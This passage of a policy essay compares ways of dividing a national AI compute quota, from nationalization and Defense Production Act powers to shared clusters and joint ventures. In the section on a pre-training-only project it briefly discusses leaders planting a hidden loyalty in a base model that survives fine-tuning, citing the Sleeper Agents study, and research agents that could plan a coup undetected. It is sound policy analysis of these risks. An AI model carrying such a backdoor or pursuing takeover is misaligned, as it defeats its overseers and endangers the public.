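A 5 percent stake would bring the state money but little control. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* lists among current proposals a "golden share", which would bring little money but let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Under a quota, if the state owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would profit whenever it gave OpenAI more compute. Equal stakes in all the existing labs would remove that reason to favor one lab over another, but the state would still lose money whenever it gave compute to a newcomer it had no stake in.

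The Cairo Review quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and reads it as an early sign of contingency planning. By contrast, the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September leaves them to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei, who heads a leading lab, suggested that the government have authority to block training runs and releases, which is the second stage. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs could afford the rules and start-ups couldn't.

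In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others. No report from the force seems to have appeared by early December. The Justice Department has set up a task force as its point of contact. The task force's duties, as listed in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, include coordinating prosecutions and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", but none concerns ownership.

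The midterm elections made regulation more likely but did little for nationalization. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports calls for a pause on advanced AI and for an independent agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* mentions a proposal to require AI companies to have a federal charter, as national banks do. It also expects the Senate's 60-vote rule to favour bipartisan bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators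 to override a veto.

### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act gives the president two main powers over supply. He can issue a priority order, which makes a company serve the government before its other customers, or an allocation order, which distributes materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defence requires. To control how a material reaches the general market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Chips might well pass that test. Unlike section 708, these powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so a hostile Congress could narrow or end them.

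During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration steel, copper and aluminium under the Controlled Materials Plan, which allotted manufacturers an amount for each quarter. The plan, which ended in 1953, is probably the closest American precedent for a divided compute quota. The rationing itself didn't lead to public ownership of the manufacturers.

In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. But the Act is poorly suited to acquiring a company, because the power it originally gave the president to requisition property expired in 1953. A 1948 conscription law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses an order for the armed forces, but he must pay fair compensation.

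President Truman tried to act without such a law. In April 1952 he ordered the Commerce Department to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the war effort needed the steel. The department left the companies' presidents in charge as its managers. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to seize the mills. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a similar power. In an opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will.

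A quota law would therefore affect whether a later takeover was legal. If Congress let the president allot compute but rejected a clause allowing him to seize labs, a seizure would be as legally weak as Truman's was. If the law allowed a takeover in an emergency, *Youngstown* would offer the labs little protection.

If the government took over the labs, it would have to pay their owners, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for property the government takes. jhallard gives 25 times revenue as a typical lab valuation in early 2026. At that multiple, a lab with Anthropic's May revenue would be worth about $1.2 trillion, roughly a sixth of annual federal spending. A cap would probably lower that price, because investors were paying for growth that the law would no longer allow.

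Under the Constitution, the government is much less likely to owe compensation for limiting the use of property than for seizing it. In 1942 the government ordered many gold mines to close so that miners would move to more urgent work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had neither occupied nor used the mines. In 2015 the Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the raisins it made them hand over. It added that a limit on production could cost growers just as much without being the same kind of taking. So Washington might have to pay for seizing a lab's chips but not for forbidding the lab to use most of them. A court might be less lenient if officials cut one lab's quota to zero and gave its share to a rival.

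### Why a government might stop, or be pulled further

Allotting compute gives the state much of the control it would get from owning the labs, and it is cheaper because private investors keep paying for the chips and staff. If a model causes a disaster, officials can blame the company, whereas they would have to answer for a lab the state owned. The Cairo Review adds that a direct takeover would raise questions of liability, intellectual property and antitrust law that nobody could settle quickly.

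Researchers can also quit. jhallard imagines the Pentagon forcing a lab to remove a model's refusals to do certain military work. A few senior people resign, the rest work less hard, and investors start to worry. The government props up the company in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. This hypothetical fits Meta's experience. Meta hired star researchers on packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard wrote, still hadn't caught up with the leading labs.

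The risk of losing researchers is a weaker reason to stop at allocation than it seems, because officials who used the quota to bully a lab could also drive them away. jhallard also concedes that the staff's leverage may shrink as AI takes over more of the research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people falls apart under pressure, but one run by 15 executives and a great deal of software is more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage.

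A quota could also lead to public ownership without anyone planning it. The labs have signed contracts for billions or tens of billions of dollars of compute because they expect rapid growth. If a cap stopped them from using it, they would still owe the money, and the government, having caused the problem, might have to rescue them. Washington did something similar in 2009, when it took about 61 percent of General Motors in a bankruptcy rescue. It sold its last shares in 2013. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that the state should welcome such a chance. He says public labs could cooperate instead of competing over ever larger training runs, and could limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public.

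### For and against public ownership

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to nationalize the AI companies without waiting for a bankruptcy. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026), he starts from what the labs themselves say. By his account, a draft bill backed by Anthropic would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He also cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Outsiders can't tell, he writes, whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026), he calls ownership a question of sovereignty and argues that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies and should give their owners nothing.

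His case is strongest where it rests on the labs' own warnings, because a company that says its product could end civilisation struggles to justify shareholder control. Altman has partly agreed, saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Confiscation without payment would need a constitutional amendment or a very different Supreme Court. In 1982, France's Constitutional Council rejected the government's first nationalization law, partly because the compensation was inadequate. A bigger problem for Ackerman, who objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, is that a seizure under the Defense Production Act would give the labs to the president who commands that state. A public corporation with an independent board might reduce the risk of a seizure of power, if board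 members could refuse the president's orders without losing their jobs.

Adam Thierer rejects both hard and soft nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says markets are a way to discover which ideas work, and that officials with a stake in AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He thinks general taxes and rules that apply to everyone could deal with the dangers.

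Under a quota, though, somebody has to choose among firms even if the state owns none of them. Thierer could fairly answer that this is a reason to oppose the quota. If a country adopted one anyway, his argument would still favour fixed rules over case-by-case decisions, and private labs over public ones, because rivals would keep testing different ideas with the compute they had. His argument is weaker against catastrophe, since people who never bought the product can't use the market to avoid the harm. He also treats equity stakes as a form of control, but a small shareholder has much less influence over a lab than an official who can halve its compute.

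### Could the state own several labs?

Nationalizing the labs wouldn't require merging them. For decades the French state owned three large commercial banks, including Société Générale and Crédit Lyonnais, which competed for the same customers. The American government owns two nuclear weapons labs, Los Alamos and Livermore. A state that owned four AI labs could give each a quarter of the quota and judge them by their results.

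But one owner can easily soften or end that rivalry. China's state-controlled telephone companies compete for subscribers, but in 2004 the authorities rotated the heads of the three largest mobile and fixed-line operators among those companies. A manager who may soon run the rival company has little reason to ruin it. The state would also pay twice whenever two of its labs ran the same experiment, so its finance ministry would keep asking why it needed both. And the state could merge them by decree, without the antitrust and compensation problems of merging private labs.

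If the government bought one lab and left the others private, it would be competing with companies whose compute it controlled. Whenever its own lab fell behind, it could help by cutting another lab's share. An independent agency could set the shares instead, but its members would have to resist pressure from a government that wanted its own lab to win.

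## Which arrangements lie between one project and many labs?

A government can divide the work of building AI as well as the compute. One organisation could train the most capable model while several others sell it, or several labs could share a building, a model or an examiner. No country has tried any of these designs under a compute cap.

To compare these arrangements, suppose the national quota is 100 units a year. Frontier training, including the experiments behind it, gets 60, and serving customers and adapting models gets 40. Each developer puts a sixth of its frontier compute into its largest training run. A fully merged project could then do a run of 10 units, while four separate labs with 15 units each could each do a run of 2.5 units.

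Most of the proposals leave details open, so the table fills them in as simply as possible.

| Design | Who holds the frontier compute | Who trains | Who sells | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training-only project | The project | The project; private firms adapt its model | Private firms | A government supervisor, over each run |
| Compulsory sale of older models | Several labs, with unequal shares | Each lab | Each lab | Each lab's managers; a regulator sets the terms of sale |
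| Two labs with mutual review | Two labs, half each | Each lab | Both labs | Each lab can delay the other's release until an agency rules |
| Shared national cluster | A national operator | Tenant labs | Tenant labs | The operator, through its schedule |
| Joint venture | The venture | The venture, with staff lent by its parent companies | The parent companies | The parents, voting on its board |
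| Central approval of large runs | The labs, except for a reserve | Each lab; one at a time uses the reserve | Each lab | An agency, for any run above a set size |

### A project that may only train the base model

The two main stages of building a model are pre-training, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, use tools or do a particular job. In the discussion under Forethought's comparison, Tom Davidson suggested that a single "Pre-Training Project" do all the pre-training and be forbidden to do almost anything else.

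The project would pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks. It could do post-training only where these two jobs require it, such as to build AI agents that do AI research or to check whether post-training methods are safe. More than five private companies would fine-tune its models, build tools and products around them, sell access, and test the safety of each use. Only the project could increase the effective compute used in pre-training (operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), so it would have no Western competitor to race, though it might still race China.

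This would avoid several of the losses from a merger. The project would have no customers to overcharge or refuse to serve. It couldn't spend huge profits on lobbying, or use its AI to sway public opinion. Engineers who adapt models would have at least six possible employers, though pre-training specialists would have only one.

One commenter on the note worried that similar sellers might not make enough money. In his example, a company spends $10 million to start selling access to a model. Alone, it earns $100 million, but if others do the same, the price falls to the cost of running the model and each company loses its $10 million. He thought this unlikely, and a quota makes it even less likely. Six firms sharing 40 units would have about 6.7 each, so none could take all the customers by cutting its price, and the limited supply would keep prices high.

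The six products would also share one base model and any fault in it. If the project's leaders planted a hidden loyalty, the firms' fine-tuning might not remove it, as ordinary safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. A government that bought from all six firms would still depend on that one model.

The largest gap is that the project's remit allows it to build AI research agents, which could give it a runaway lead. A model that excels at research would probably be good at hacking and planning too, so the project could be very powerful without selling anything. Davidson says more work is needed to see whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

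Parliament or Congress could still make it harder for the project to exceed its remit by passing a law that fixes its budget and forbids it to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby. Under a quota, the supervisor could also release compute only for listed runs and tests. But meters only count operations, so they can't show whether an agent is planning an experiment or a coup. A more promising rule would require the project to give each model to the firms on the day its own staff begin using it. The firms would notice a delay and, like any competitor, would have reason to complain because it would cost them money. The rule would need an exception for dangerous models, and the project could abuse that exception.

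Legal limits on a company's business tend to loosen. The 1982 settlement that broke up the telephone company AT&T barred its regional successors from long-distance service, information services and making equipment. A court lifted the ban on information services in 1991, and in 1996, after the companies had lobbied hard, Congress gave them a way into the other two businesses. A pre-training project that couldn't lobby might still have allies in government who would lobby for it.

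Belfield describes a similar split for his allied partnership, which could send finished models to licensed companies or agencies to adapt and sell. He compares the partnership to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would check that licensees didn't copy the model or fine-tune it to have dangerous abilities. The check on fine-tuning matters a great deal under a quota, because a firm that put a quarter of its 6.7 units into further training would use a sixth as much compute as the base model's training run. The law would therefore have to limit further training, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

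The chip maker TSMC is a commercial version of this arrangement. It manufactures chips for designers who compete with one another and sells no chips of its own design. Customers would hesitate to show TSMC their plans if it competed with them, which discourages it from doing so. A project with a legal monopoly would face much less of that pressure.

### Making the leader sell its older models

Forethought would require the leading lab to sell models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one to its rivals. The leader would also have to offer the public cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The labs would stay separate, and the leader would keep its newest model.

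Suppose the leader holds 30 of the 60 frontier units and three rivals hold 10 each. The leader's biggest run uses 5 units and each rival's about 1.7. The rule would entitle the rivals to buy a model worth 0.5 units, which is worse than what they can already train, so they would gain nothing until the leader's algorithms became more than 3.3 times as efficient as theirs. If the leader held 48 units and the rivals 4 each, the rule would help at once, because the rivals could buy a model worth 0.8 units, while their own biggest runs would use less than 0.7.

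A tenfold gap is a long lead at ordinary speeds, about 25 months if algorithms improve threefold a year and 15 months if they improve sixfold. If a lab's AI improved itself and its algorithms became ten times better in a month, the rule would limit the lead to about a month. A government worried about ordinary dominance could set the ratio at two instead of ten, which would allow a lead of about eight months at the threefold rate.

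The expected failure is that the monopolist hoards its best models. One of the note's writers points out in the discussion that it could sell weaker models at a high price and use the best ones to extend its lead. AT&T's history offers some support. In 1956, the company settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties. Other firms got its older inventions, but AT&T still dominated American telephone service until its break-up in 1984. Every sale would also put model weights in another company's hands, so the buyers would need good security too.

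### Two laboratories that review each other

Under this design, two labs would hold 30 units each, so the largest training run would use 5 units, half of what a merged project could use. Before either lab released a model or used it widely inside the company, the other lab would read the safety case and test the model. An objection would delay the release for a fixed time while an agency decided.

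A commenter on Forethought's note gives the main reason to keep the number of labs small. He compares building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic, so more projects mean more draws. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 percent with two projects and 26 percent with six. One of the note's writers replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe, and that a single lab which succeeded could show the others how. The same writer later guessed that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

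Reviewing each other's work could offset the added risk of having several labs. If two labs each caught half of the other's fatal mistakes, each lab's chance of disaster would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent, and together they would be about as risky as one unreviewed lab. Six labs would have to catch about 83 percent of one another's fatal mistakes to match that. Nobody knows how many mistakes a rival would catch.

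Los Alamos and Livermore are the obvious precedent for labs that review each other, though they did so only occasionally for most of the Cold War. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, October 2026) describes a framework, endorsed by Trump, under which AI companies would police themselves "and potentially each other". The framework is voluntary, so a lab could refuse to let a rival inspect it.

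Critics would expect leaks, since the reviewers would learn how their competitor trains its models. The commenters also argue that security is only as good as the weakest lab's, and that more labs have more people who might talk. One of Forethought's writers replies that the American government could probably protect two to five projects at RAND's security level 4, and perhaps at level 5. Lenient reviews seem at least as likely as leaks, because each lab knows that the other will soon review its own model.

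In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests spreading cooperating non-profit labs across countries, under democratic control, partly to avoid a single point of failure. He adds in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024) that such a network could decentralise power. According to another commenter on Forethought's note, he has also proposed a coalition whose members would train at the same time on separate clusters. That would stop any member from getting far ahead, provided their runs were about the same size.

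### A shared national cluster

In one arrangement, a national operator would own or lease the chips, and four labs would train on them as tenants. Each lab would have 15 units and do training runs of 2.5 units. Because the machines are shared, the labs could also take turns doing one large run a year. If the operator set aside 10 units for that run, the lab whose turn it was could train a model as big as a merged project's, and the four labs would divide the other 50 units equally.

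The European physics laboratory CERN works somewhat like this. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, built separate detectors on the same particle collider and analysed their data independently. In July 2012 both announced that they had found a particle that looked like the Higgs boson, so each result supported the other. AI tenants would have less reason to cooperate than the physicists, because they would be selling products.

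Americans are already pooling compute for science. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have pledged tools and computing credits to a consortium for the Genesis Mission. The start-up National Compute is building a grid that combines capacity from many providers and charges users for what they use, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*. It has 750 megawatts allocated and wants 2 gigawatts by 2030. Neither scheme has yet operated under a cap. The hardest question under a quota would be how to divide the compute. The White House hasn't said how it will split the Genesis credits among more than 15 agencies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*.

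The most likely failure is that the tenant labs capture the operator and keep newcomers out, because each tenant's share would fall from 15 units to 12 if a fifth lab got an equal place. The operator could reserve a tenth of the compute for newcomers and decide on admissions without the tenants, but it would still depend on them for technical advice. Its engineers would also see every lab's work, which would make them targets for spies and for the other tenants.

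The operator could spread the cluster over several sites, but Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when training was distributed. He also thinks distributed clusters are harder to secure and inspect. The delay would waste much more of a quota counted in chips than of one counted in operations.

### A joint venture of existing labs

The labs could stay separate companies and jointly own another that trains a base model for all of them. Each parent would adapt the model and sell its own version. If four labs gave the venture all 60 frontier units, its biggest run would use 10. If each lab kept 5 units for itself, the venture's biggest run would shrink to about 6.7, and each parent could still do runs of 0.8. Those smaller runs would keep each parent's team in practice and give the parent a fallback if it left the venture. Under American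 law, a joint run is easier to defend than a promise not to train separately.

Japan has the closest existing body. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda set up a company, now called Noetra, in which each initially took a stake of more than 10 percent, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*. Under the plan described in Asia Today's *日 ‘AI 국가연합’ 출범…소프트뱅크·NEC·혼다·소니, 1조 파라미터 美中추격*, SoftBank and NEC build the base model, Honda and Sony apply it to products such as cars, robots and games, and any Japanese company may adapt it. The state will provide up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) over five years, starting with ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026, with the rest tied to progress, according to Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*.

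By July 2026 Noetra had 44 investors. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) says that engineers on loan from member companies and research institutes form the core of Noetra's staff, and that Noetra plans to open a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in June 2028. Noetra has not yet shown that this arrangement produces a strong model. Its founders also had less to lose from the arrangement than OpenAI or Anthropic would, since Honda and Sony don't depend on selling frontier models.

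Rivals in a joint venture may hold back their best people and ideas. Sematech, a consortium that American chip makers formed in 1987 with federal money, at first planned to develop manufacturing processes together. Its members were reluctant to share their secrets, so it turned to improving the equipment they all bought. An AI venture might share data-centre software while each parent kept its best training methods to itself.

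If the venture worked well, it could become a monopoly. The parents would gradually stop training large models, and a newcomer would need the parents' consent to get either a share of the quota or the joint model. The pre-training-only project avoids this conflict by not letting its sellers own it. A law could also require the venture to license its model to outsiders. Noetra plans to license its own model to Japanese firms.

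### Central approval of the largest runs

Forethought also suggests keeping several labs but requiring a central agency's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable AI. In the numerical example, the agency would reserve 10 units for one large run a year and divide the other 50 among four labs, giving each 12.5. Each lab could train models using up to 2.1 units without approval. Once a year the agency could let one lab use the reserve, refuse them all, or carry the compute over.

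A draft treaty in Forethought's plan for an international project has a similar rule. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and would have to accept checks that the model couldn't automate much AI research. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved. Belfield cites rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments, which already need advance permission, as precedents for the power to refuse a run. Launch regulators, however, don't also have to divide a fixed quota among companies.

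One commenter thinks that regulation this close is really centralisation. One of the note's writers disagrees, and uses "centralised" only for a country in which one project does all the pre-training. That definition fits the usual case, but if the same lab won the reserve every year, the country would have something close to a single project. The winner's 10-unit run would be 4.8 times as big as the other labs could manage, a lead of about 17 months at a rate of threefold a year, and the winner would have the best record when the next competition began. The agency could bar a lab from winning twice in a row or make each winner license its model to the others.

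### The designs side by side

In this table, an "independent reviewer" is a company or lab that can build or adapt frontier models itself, doesn't answer to the developer's managers, and has a right to examine the model. Government inspectors don't count, because any of the designs could have them.

| Design | Largest run (units) | Independent reviewers | Sellers | Likely failure | Closest existing body |
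|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One merged project | 10 | 0 | 1 | Abuse of power | Manhattan Project |
| Pre-training-only project | 10 | 6, after training | 6 | Project exceeds its remit | TSMC |
| Joint venture | 10 | 0 | 4 | Slide into monopoly | Noetra |
| Central approval | 10 with approval, 2.1 without | Up to 3, if the agency consults rivals | 4 | Same lab keeps winning | Launch licensing |
| Shared cluster | 2.5, or 10 if tenants take turns | 0 | 4 | Capture by tenants | CERN |
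| Two labs with mutual review | 5 | 1 | 2 | Leaks or leniency | Los Alamos and Livermore |
| Compulsory sale of older models | 5 | 3, for older models only | 4 | Leader hoards its best model | AT&T after 1956 |
| Four separate labs | 2.5 | 0 | 4 | Racing | Today's American labs |

The table lists no reviewers for four separate labs because competition alone gives no lab the right to inspect a rival's work. A shared cluster could add that right, but it would also lead to more leaks. The six firms around a pre-training-only project can study its finished model, but they can't stop the training run.

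Some designs would also be easier to abandon than others. A government could later merge two labs or end a yearly competition for the reserve. A pre-training-only project would be harder to undo, because after several years nobody else in the country would have recently trained a large base model, and a second project would have to hire from the first. To guard against that, the government could let each of the six firms use one unit a year to train its own small base models. The project would then have 54 units instead of 60, and its biggest run would fall from 10 units to 9.
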